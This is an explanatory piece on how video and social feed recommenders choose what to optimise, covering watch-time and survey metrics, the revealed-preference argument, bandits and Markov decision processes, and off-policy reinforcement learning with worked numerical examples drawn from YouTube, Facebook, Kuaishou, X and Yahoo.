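*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on Kuaishou's system for generating recommendations, goes further and makes the percentile itself the measure of success. It also compares each user only with her own past. A video that lasts *d* seconds goes into the group

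*F*(*d*) = ⌊log_β(*d* + ε)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, β sets how wide the groups are, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm stable for very short videos. With β = 2, one group holds videos of 16 to 32 seconds and another holds those of 256 to 512 seconds. The score for a new view is

*q* = (past play times in the group no longer than the new one) / (all past play times in the group)

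Say Ana plays 20 seconds of a 30-second clip and 60 seconds of a five-minute video:

| | 30-second clip | Five-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Her past play times in the group, in seconds | 5, 9, 14, 20, 28 | 45, 60, 110, 170, 240 |
| New play time | 20 | 60 |
| Rank among the five | 4th | 2nd |
| **Score *q*** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

The long video gets three times as much watch time as the short clip, but the clip's score is twice as high. The system then gives a reward of +1 to videos with scores in the top quarter of each training batch, −1 to any video the user disliked, and 0 to everything else. If the scores were spread evenly, the cut-off would be 0.75, so only the clip would get +1.

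In a live test against the system's previous version, this reward raised time spent in the main Kuaishou app by 0.227% and likes by 2.9%. Neither version was trained on raw seconds, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the length correction.

The correction also discards useful information. It compares long videos only with other long videos, so roughly the same share of each length group scores above 0.75 for every user. If Ana gets more out of documentaries than clips, the score can't reflect that. And a long video that she slept through still scores close to 1.

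### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told users that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news* reported. The feed would rank posts from friends and family higher and posts from publishers and brands lower. Zuckerberg wanted less "passive content", which the Benton Institute's *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018) describes as videos and articles that people just watch or read.

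This helps with the problem of the sleeping viewer, because someone who is asleep doesn't comment. Facebook was also willing, at least in public, to give up some viewing for it. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) describes the company touting a fall in time spent. However, the measured gains for users were small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

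The new goal also promoted arguments that users regretted. A comment may be a cousin's congratulations or an insult in a fight between strangers, and a ranker that rewards predicted comments promotes both. Facebook eventually considered this a serious enough fault in ranking political posts that in 2021 it stopped giving predicted comments and shares any weight there. At the 2024 workshop, two other platforms said they also modified their ranking for political and health content.

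Evidence from X suggests that replies are a poor guide to what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, then used a rank correlation to compare these with each user's stated values. The correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

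Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the averages were 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values (0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm favoured conflicted slightly with them (−0.15).

Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts that clash with their values and X then shows them more such posts, but the researchers haven't tested this causally. Their results for people's own likes, reposts and replies are based on 961 actions by 149 people, and the reply weight they cite comes from the 2023 code.

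### The argument that engagement reveals preference

All these metrics rest on an idea that economists call *revealed preference*, which holds that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements are. The argument for applying this idea to a feed has four premises.

1. The log records Ana's choices.
2. She knows what she is choosing.
3. What she chooses in the moment is what she would choose on reflection.
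4. What she would choose on reflection is good for her.

If all four hold, higher engagement means the feed is doing her more good. YouTube made most of this inference in 2012, when it wrote that more watching "signals to us that they're happier".

Premise 1 fails for the sleeping viewer, because she chose nothing. Premise 2 fails for clickbait, premise 3 for the regretted argument, and premise 4 for the unsafe diet. Better measurement of behaviour can greatly reduce the first two problems. For example, an app can pause and ask whether anyone is still there, or ignore taps that lead to only eight seconds of viewing.

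Serious evidence still supports the argument. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds sorted mostly by time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms have also kept some users on such feeds for months or years, and those users come back less often. People give more thought to opening an app the next day than to letting the next video start, so the drop in visits is harder to attribute to impulse.

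Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute premise 3. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may instead be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even while reaching into it.

In their model, an impulsive self and a considered self share control of each user, and only the considered self's judgement counts as what the user really wants. After each item there is a probability *p*, which they call *moreishness*, that the item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves to the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to continue. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that.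 The time each item takes would be worth *W* elsewhere.

A session therefore has two parts. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then impulse keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each costs her *W*. Adding these up gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

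If the net value would be negative, the considered self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
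| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the session length. If Ana's sessions grow from five items to ten, the app's value to her may have doubled or disappeared. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with a net value of zero.

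They don't conclude that moreish content is bad, and in another of their examples moreish items are also more valuable. If *v* = 2 + *p* and *q* stays at 0.8, the net value rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at *p* = 0.55. Session length keeps growing until *p* reaches about 0.90, where Ana watches 14.5 items and gains nothing. Longer sessions therefore go with higher net value up to the peak and lower net value between there and 0.90, and session lengths alone don't show where the change happens.

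The model shows what could happen on a platform designed only to please its users, but not how often it does happen. It also defines the cautious self as the real one, which is open to doubt, since someone who has fun scrolling and feels guilty later may be wrong to feel guilty. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes users know in advance how long they tend to overstay, so on average they never lose by opening the app. People who underestimate this could end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

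### What Twitter users said they wanted

Measuring how far premise 3 fails in practice requires asking people about the posts a real algorithm chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, hiding them from the user as it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

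Participants then judged all these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, which emotions its author expressed, and how it made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to political opponents, and how it changed their view of each side.

The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations (SD). On a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

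| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| **Wants tweets like this, political tweets** | **−0.18** |

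Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Yet users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in date order. So premise 3 holds up poorly for political tweets and only barely holds for all tweets together. Readers' happiness also rose a little, which doesn't fit the view that engagement ranking only makes people miserable.

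Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the algorithm favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined over 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a person's posts linking to lower-quality news drew more engagement than the same person's posts linking to higher-quality news.

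Milli and colleagues then tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten of the twenty or so tweets for each user. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

A drawback of ranking by users' stated preferences was that nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Given the choice, many users preferred tweets they agreed with. Milli and colleagues got a better result by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, which greatly reduced it without increasing the share of like-minded content. But that rule relies on someone's judgment that hostility is bad, as well as on users' wishes.

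The pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side to promote. A platform has far more posts to choose from. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey), and their reactions to single tweets are weak evidence about lasting attitudes.

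### Asking users directly

For years, platforms have responded to this criticism by asking users about individual posts and training on their answers. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already doing so. Few users answer, so engineers train a model on the answers they get to predict what everyone else would have said, and use the predictions to help rank posts.

By 2022 YouTube described its aim as "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. It measured this by asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. YouTube now decides whom to ask and about which videos, which it didn't do with its old star ratings.

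Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and viewers can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, which gives at most about one answer per 10,000 views. To keep behavioural data from outweighing the answers, they gave the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranking model. This improved their satisfaction metrics in live tests.

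Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate on a five-point scale how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook's owner, Meta, credits the survey model with gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to company figures reported by Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% before the surveys to over 70% after.

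These questions measure different things. Kuaishou's appears while the video is playing and mostly measures enjoyment. Meta's doesn't establish endorsement, because a video can match Ana's interest in celebrity feuds perfectly even if she wishes she watched fewer of them. *Retentive Relevance*, by other Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), asks whether people would return to the platform for similar content, which is closer to a forecast of behaviour. Facebook has also asked whether a post was worth the reader's time, which does address endorsement. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to that question reduced views of misinformation by 12%. No survey of this kind measures whether content benefits the viewer, since the viewer of the diet video would give it five stars.

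Surveys are biased too. Even when engineers choose whom to ask at random, they can't control who answers. Suppose heavy users answer 4% of the time and light users 1%. Engineers can correct for this by counting each light user's answer four times, which is called *inverse propensity weighting*. This works as long as the people who answer within each group resemble those who don't. If people ignore the question because the app has annoyed them, the survey misses unhappy users, and reweighting can't correct for that. Kuaishou also waits to ask until someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so its survey leaves out videos people skip immediately.

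The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, hardly anyone picks less than 4. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

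Predicting the answers of people who were never asked is even harder. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Li and colleagues support their survey by showing that satisfied viewers engage more and dissatisfied viewers engage less, which means the answers aren't random. But a survey adds most on videos where it disagrees with behaviour, and agreement with behaviour can't be used to check its answers on those videos.

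The other way to ask people is to give them controls. YouTube has had a "Not interested" button for years, but *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports that 44% of 300 American users surveyed didn't know it existed. Those who knew of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control apart from following accounts. But those few provide useful information. When Facebook added clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to its model of what people dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10% less common.

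Controls introduced in 2026 let users state their interests in words. Ana can write that she wants more bread-baking and fewer celebrity feuds, instead of waiting for a feud to appear and dismissing it. Participants in the 2024 workshop had hoped that generative AI would make this possible, but they foresaw that the main obstacle would be effort, since people who rarely press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence. Written requests reflect what users endorse better than taps do, but they can still have the drawback that Milli and colleagues found, because someone who asks for less political abuse may mean only abuse of her own side.

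## When recommendation is a reinforcement learning problem

Besides choosing what to count, such as minutes, likes or survey answers, a platform has to choose how far ahead to count. A ranker that adds up the predicted reactions to one post counts only what happens with that post. Reinforcement learning can also count what happens later, but many recommenders that learn from feedback don't use it, and people apply the term loosely. Ana's app could show the same thumbnails while solving any of three different problems.

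### Prediction, bandits and decision processes

*Click prediction* is supervised learning. Given the features *x* of an impression and an item *a*, the model estimates

P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a*)

where *y* is 1 for a tap and 0 otherwise. Choosing an item is not part of the problem.

A *contextual bandit* includes the choice. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it as a series of rounds:

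1. The app observes the user and the available items. This is the context.
2. It picks one item and receives a reward, such as 1 for a tap.
3. It updates its rule for choosing, without ever learning what the other items would have earned.

The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over all rounds. *Regret* measures the shortfall:

regret = E[total reward from the best item in every round] − E[total reward from the items chosen]

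In a bandit problem, the choice of what to show doesn't affect who arrives next or what they will like. If the app shows Ana a poor video, it loses only one tap.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, drops that assumption, so what the app shows now can change the situation in which it chooses next. The table lists the five parts of an MDP, adapted from the version that Ben Ayed and colleagues used for their live video service.

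| Part | In a video app |
|---|---|
| State *s* | Ana's embedding and the last *L* videos she was shown, with her reaction to each |
| Action *a* | The next video |
| Transition *P* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the video shown. She may save it, skip it or leave |
| Reward *R* | Minutes watched, or a weighted sum of reactions such as saves and hides |
| Discount factor γ | A number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay |

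"Markov" means the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. No app fully achieves this, since its log doesn't record that Ana's train is about to arrive. A larger *L* captures more of her history but greatly increases the number of possible states.

Training aims for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the discounted sum of present and later rewards:

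*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. How much a reward counts after a day or a week also depends on the length of a step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two systems that differ in both. The shopping site Taobao used a discount factor of 0.5 with daily steps, so a sale a week away counted for less than 1% of its value. Meta used 0.9998 with one-minute steps for advertising bids, so a result a day away still counted for 75%.

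A bandit algorithm may also give up reward now to improve its estimates for later rounds, which makes it easy to mistake for a method that plans ahead. An MDP also covers how recommendations affect the user, such as whether Ana stays.

### Exploration and the Yahoo front page

Suppose the app has shown a cooking clip 10,000 times, with a tap rate of 6%, and a new baking clip 100 times, with a tap rate of 4%. A *greedy* rule, which always shows the item with the highest estimated tap rate, will never show the baking clip again. If the 4% was bad luck and the true rate is 8%, the app will never collect the data to correct its estimate.

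The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy*, which shows a random item in a small share ε of impressions. This wastes many of them on items that are already known to be poor. An *upper-confidence* rule explores more selectively by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated tap rate + α / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of times the app has shown the item, and α sets how much the app explores. With α = 1, the cooking clip scores 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07 and the baking clip scores 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the app shows the baking clip. If the baking clip's tap rate stays at 4%, its score drops to 0.07 after about 1,100 showings in total, and the cooking clip returns. By then the app has received about 20 fewer taps than if it had kept showing the cooking clip. If the baking clip's tap rate turns out to be 8%, it stays ahead.

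Li and colleagues extended this rule to individual readers with an algorithm called LinUCB. It assumes that the expected reward of article *a* is a weighted sum of the reader's features, *x*ᵀθₐ, and picks the article with the highest

*x*ᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(*x*ᵀ**A**ₐ⁻¹*x*)

The first term is the estimate from weights θ̂ₐ fitted to earlier readers. The matrix **A**ₐ starts as the identity matrix and adds *xx*ᵀ for each reader who has seen the article, so the second term is large for kinds of reader who have rarely seen it. If the features only recorded which of five groups a reader belonged to, the second term would be α/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier readers from the same group who saw the article. LinUCB would then work almost the same as running the simple rule separately in each group.

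They tested it on data from Yahoo's front page, which featured one article at a time from a small pool that editors refreshed every hour. For a random selection of visits in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the article at random. The researchers replayed about 36 million of these visits, and the algorithm chose an article for each one. If its choice matched the article the reader had been shown, the researchers counted the result and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise, they skipped the visit. Because the original choices were random, the counted visits give an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have done live, as long as visits don't affect each other.

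The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice. They come from traffic where the system showed whichever article then had the highest estimated click rate, while exploration took place on separate traffic. The last column gives the results when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Method | Uses reader's features | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
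| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than plain ε-greedy. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same features got 10.8% more. Without features, the upper-confidence rule did no better than ε-greedy when both used all the data.

With 1% of the data, the pattern reversed. Smarter exploration alone gained 9.7%, while features alone gained 2.3%. A version of LinUCB that also shared information between articles gained 20.1%. So the exploration method matters most when the system has little evidence about each item. Yahoo's editors kept the pool of articles small, but an app with 20 million videos has little evidence about most of them.

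### Clickbait or the better video

Exploration doesn't help when the cost of a choice arrives later and the reward leaves it out. Suppose the app can show Ana one of two videos. The clickbait earns 3 minutes now and leaves a 0.5 chance that she stays for another video, which she watches for 5 minutes. The better video earns 2 minutes and leaves a 0.8 chance of the same 5-minute view. Their expected returns are

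clickbait: 3 + γ × 0.5 × 5 = 3 + 2.5γ

better video: 2 + γ × 0.8 × 5 = 2 + 4γ

| Discount factor γ | Clickbait | Better video | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Clickbait |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.00 | Clickbait |
| 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 5.25 | 5.60 | Better video |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.00 | Better video |

Recommending the better video loses 1 minute of watch time now but gains an expected 1.5 minutes later, so it yields more discounted watch time when 1.5γ > 1, or γ > 2/3. A bandit algorithm rewarded with the minutes watched on the current video would choose the clickbait, and more data would make it do so more reliably.

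Longer sessions need a general version of this sum. The value of showing video *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the sum runs over possible next states *s*′ and the maximum over the videos the app could show there. In Ana's case there are two next states. Staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 0.

Looking ahead doesn't always favour the better video over clickbait. If the chance of another view after the clickbait were 0.7, the clickbait's return would be 3 + 3.5γ, which is higher than the better video's 2 + 4γ at every discount factor up to 1. The better video wins in the original example only because more people stay after it. When the reward is minutes watched, looking further ahead can therefore also favour videos that just make people want to keep watching.

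If Ana were equally likely to stay after either video, future rewards would add the same amount to both returns, and a bandit algorithm would be enough. Facebook built a test for this into Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform. According to Rawat, the test fits a model to the logs. If nothing in the current state helps predict the next one, the problem isn't sequential and a supervised score is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the system's action and predicts reward, the problem is only a bandit. Whether Ana is still in the app depends on which video the system shows her and also predicts reward, so her case is an MDP.

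### Retraining and tuning without a reinforcement learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning is the name of both a problem and a family of methods for solving it. Nearly every feed has the problem, because what it shows affects whether people stay and what they do next. Far fewer use the methods. A reasonable test is whether training gives a choice credit for the rewards that come after it. (Many researchers also count bandit algorithms, as the special case with no later effects.)

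Engineers can retrain a click predictor every night on the results of its own recommendations. Like a reinforcement learning system, it acts, observes what happens and changes its behaviour. But its training treats every impression separately, so its predictions improve without it ever optimising for the future. If the same system predicted minutes instead of clicks and chose between Ana's two videos, it would show the clickbait, record about 3 minutes, predict 3 minutes the next day and show the clickbait again. Even when the better video kept her watching, the extra 5 minutes would count towards the video that followed. The system most resembles a greedy bandit algorithm, and it can abandon a good baking clip for the same reason that algorithm can.

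A small change to the training label can make it harder to say whether a recommender uses reinforcement learning. If engineers train the predictor on minutes watched over the rest of the session, its prediction for a video includes the viewing that follows, and sorting by that prediction favors videos that lead to more watching overall. The predictor is then estimating a return under the policy that produced the logged data. Choosing the videos with the highest estimates, collecting new data and estimating again is a slow version of *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method, so whether to call the system reinforcement learning at that point is mostly a matter of taste.

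Engineers who tune score weights by A/B test also optimise over time, but without estimating transition probabilities. Suppose one version of the app ranks by minutes on the current video, and a second gives extra weight to videos after which people tend to stay. If every user faced Ana's choice, the first version would average 5.5 minutes per visit and the second 6.0, so the engineers would launch the second. They are searching directly for a better policy, and the test measures the total result, including how early recommendations affect later viewing.

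This search is slow and crude. Each test produces one result for a whole set of weights, so it can't show which recommendations helped. Outcomes during the test count fully and later ones don't count at all, so the result can depend on when the test ends, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

A company may therefore have spent years selecting its feed for long-term engagement, even if the code contains only predictions and fixed weights. The model doesn't plan ahead, but when deciding what to launch, the company has favoured versions that kept people coming back.

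### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Rawat reviewed deployments across several industries and found few that were adequately documented. In recommendation and elsewhere, companies usually use the learned policy for a narrow task within a system that already works.

YouTube used reinforcement learning for retrieval, where the learned policy was one of several systems that supplied candidate videos to a separate ranker. The main correction in its method raised watch time by a little under 1%. YouTube has also tested a method for choosing whole slates of videos.

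At Facebook, a policy trained with Horizon decided whether to send or drop some notifications. This is a natural MDP, because a notification can bring Ana back tonight but too many could lead her to mute the app. The reward counted her later activity and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. The policy estimated the long-term value of both actions and computed

P(send) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*Q*(send) − *Q*(drop)))

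If sending is worth 1.2 and dropping is worth 1.6, the result is 0.40. A separate controller adjusted the sending threshold to keep the total number of notifications close to the old system's. The new policy replaced a supervised model and increased activity and meaningful interactions. In A/B tests, it typically performed about as well as the old system at first, then improved as it began to learn from its own decisions.

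Taobao used reinforcement learning to rank new products, with a state that described the product rather than the shopper. Showing a new product builds up a record of views and sales, which affects how well it does later. The policy gave each product a score for its future value, and the ranker combined that score with the predicted click rate. In a one-week test in early 2021, page views of new products rose by 8.67% and the value of their sales by 18.03%. Both figures cover new products only, so some of the gain may have come from established products losing views and sales.

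Reinforcement learning can also set the weights in a ranking formula. Kuaishou has used a learned policy to do this, with users' return visits included in the reward. Similarly, Meta trained a policy on logged advertising data to tune a couple of dozen parameters in an existing bidding rule. It deployed only the new parameter values, not the neural networks it had used to find them. In two tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, the new values improved the company's performance metric by 0.17% and 0.16%.

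Reinforcement learning also helps train some models that generate recommendations directly. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one that replaces separate retrieval and ranking. By June 2025, the model handled about a quarter of requests in the main parts of Kuaishou's two apps.

### How much prediction still does

Most documented systems still rely mainly on ordinary prediction. *X For You Feed Algorithm* mentions no reinforcement learning, and X orders the feed by a weighted sum of predictions, which does not require it, though X may use it elsewhere.

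Ben Ayed and colleagues call supervised learning the common approach and say that web-scale use of reinforcement learning "remains scarce". They say this is because hundreds of millions of items are hard to explore efficiently, and because rebuilding a working pipeline is expensive and risky.

Their own system shows how much reinforcement learning can depend on prediction. They trained the policy on users simulated by an existing supervised model, rather than letting an untrained policy experiment on real people. The reward was a weighted sum of the reactions that model predicted, and the policy's network started from the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning let the policy account for later rewards, which in the live test increased the length of sessions with at least ten interactions by 4.71%. If the supervised model is wrong about how people react to an unusual sequence of videos,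 the policy learns from the same error.

The gains elsewhere are mostly small. Rawat puts the typical improvement at one or two percent over a well-tuned existing system. That can be worth a lot to a large platform, but it means the older methods had already captured most of the measurable value. This estimate may be too high, because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

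Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* gives the bluntest assessment, saying that reinforcement learning had previously shown "limited impact in traditional architectures". This is a general judgement, not a test result, and Kuaishou had a reason to be hard on those architectures because it was presenting a replacement. Still, the judgement fits the small gains reported elsewhere. One plausible explanation is that hundreds of competing goals entered Kuaishou's older pipeline at different stages, so a policy controlling one stage could choose a video for its long-term value, and a later stage with different goals could then remove it.

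It is harder to judge from the first results whether a single generative model solves this. OneRec raised time spent by 0.54% in the main Kuaishou app and 1.24% in the Lite version, but those figures compare the whole new system with the old one, so they include the effects of a new architecture and ten times as much computation as well as reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict the next video from logged behaviour, as a supervised recommender does. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives separate results for the reinforcement learning stage of OneRec's successor. Depending on which of three rewards was used, time spent in the main app rose by 0.27% to 0.30%, while likes rose by 2.4% to 7.0%.

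## Learning a policy from logged recommendations

Companies seldom let an untrained policy experiment on real users. Instead, they train it on logs of recommendations that other systems chose. Training one policy on another's data is called *off-policy learning*. Its best-documented use in recommendation is a retrieval policy at YouTube, for which Chen and colleagues published the formulas, two small simulations and a series of live tests. Their neural network is dated, but later work still builds on their off-policy corrections.

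### What the policy chose and what it earned

The policy was one of many *candidate generators*, the retrieval models that propose candidate videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. It passed its candidates to a ranker and did not decide which videos appeared on the page.

A recommended video earned a reward of zero if the user didn't click it, and otherwise a reward that depended on what the user did. Chen and colleagues did not publish the exact formula. Training then credited each video with a return *R*, the discounted sum of its own reward and those that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. If Ana taps a cooking clip at seven in the evening and watches two more videos before bed, the clip gets some credit for all three, but none for whether she comes back next week.

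A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one entry at a time, condensed each user's history into a list of numbers *s*, the state. The policy was a softmax over millions of videos:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*s* · *v*ₐ / *T*) / Σ_b exp(*s* · *v*_b / *T*)

In this formula, *v*ₐ is the embedding of video *a*, the sum runs over every video *b*, and *T* is a *temperature*, normally 1, that controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The result is the probability that the system picks video *a*. YouTube's 2016 retrieval model used almost the same formula, with the same computational shortcuts, but to calculate the probability that the user had watched a video.

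### The policy gradient

In a single state, the policy's expected return is

*J* = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *R*(*s*, *a*)

Training has to adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises *J* fastest, which is its gradient, ∇*J*. Only π depends on the parameters, so ∇*J* = Σₐ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇π(*a* | *s*). This sum needs the return of every video in the catalogue, and the system knows the returns only of those it showed. A small piece of calculus gets around that. Because ∇log π = ∇π / π, it is possible to replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

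∇*J* = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Each term is now weighted by the probability of picking that video, so the sum is an average over the policy's own picks. The system can estimate this average by making recommendations and averaging *R* ∇log π over the results. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For a whole session, it adds up one such term per recommendation.

With a softmax, the rule raises the score of the picked video by (learning rate) × *R* × (1 − π) and lowers every other video's score by (learning rate) × *R* × (that video's probability). For example, a policy might give three videos probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with a learning rate of 0.1. If it picks the third and the return is 10, the scores change by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, and the third video's probability rises from 20% to 46%. A return of 1 would raise it to 22%, and a return of 0 would leave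 all three probabilities unchanged.

So even a poor video gets a push upwards whenever someone clicks it. The method still works, because good videos get bigger pushes and each push lowers the rest. Averaged over many picks, the expected change in video *j*'s score is proportional to

π(*j*) × (*R*(*j*) − *J*)

which is positive for videos that beat the policy's average and negative for those that don't. But this holds only if the policy being trained also made the picks.

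### Ten items and a bad log

At YouTube, other recommenders had made many of the logged picks, and training changed the policy many times between batches of logs. Chen and colleagues show the damage this does with an example of ten items, numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward is its number. Users have no state, and nothing carries over from one choice to the next. An old policy, β, favours the worst items, picking item 1 ten times in 55, item 2 nine times in 55, and so on down to item 10, which it picks once in 55.

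Suppose engineers run REINFORCE on this log as though the new policy had written it. Item *j* gets upward pushes in proportion to β(*j*)*R*(*j*), since that is how often it appears times what it earns. It gets downward pushes in proportion to its own probability π(*j*). These balance when

π(*j*) = β(*j*)*R*(*j*) / Σ_b β(*b*)*R*(*b*)

Training therefore settles on reward times logged frequency.

| Item and its reward | Share of the log | After naive training | After corrected training |
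|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |
| **Expected reward** | **4.0** | **5.5** | **10** |

The naive policy improves on the log, but it picks the best item no more often than the worst. The middle items win because they are tolerable and the old policy showed them fairly often. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the formula already describes what happens with an unlimited log. If the old policy had shown only item 1, the new one would learn to show only item 1. (These are the results of one round of training, before the new policy has produced any data of its own.)

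### Weighting each log entry

The correction multiplies each log entry by an *importance weight*, the new policy's probability of the logged pick divided by the old policy's:

*w* = π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)

In the average over the log, β cancels:

Σₐ β(*a* | *s*) × [π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)] × *R* ∇log π = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *R* ∇log π = ∇*J*

If the new policy starts by picking all ten items equally, a log entry for item 10 gets a weight of 0.1 / (1/55) = 5.5 and an entry for item 1 gets 0.55. The tenfold difference in weight makes up for item 10 appearing a tenth as often as item 1. Training then shifts the policy toward picking item 10, and its expected reward approaches 10.

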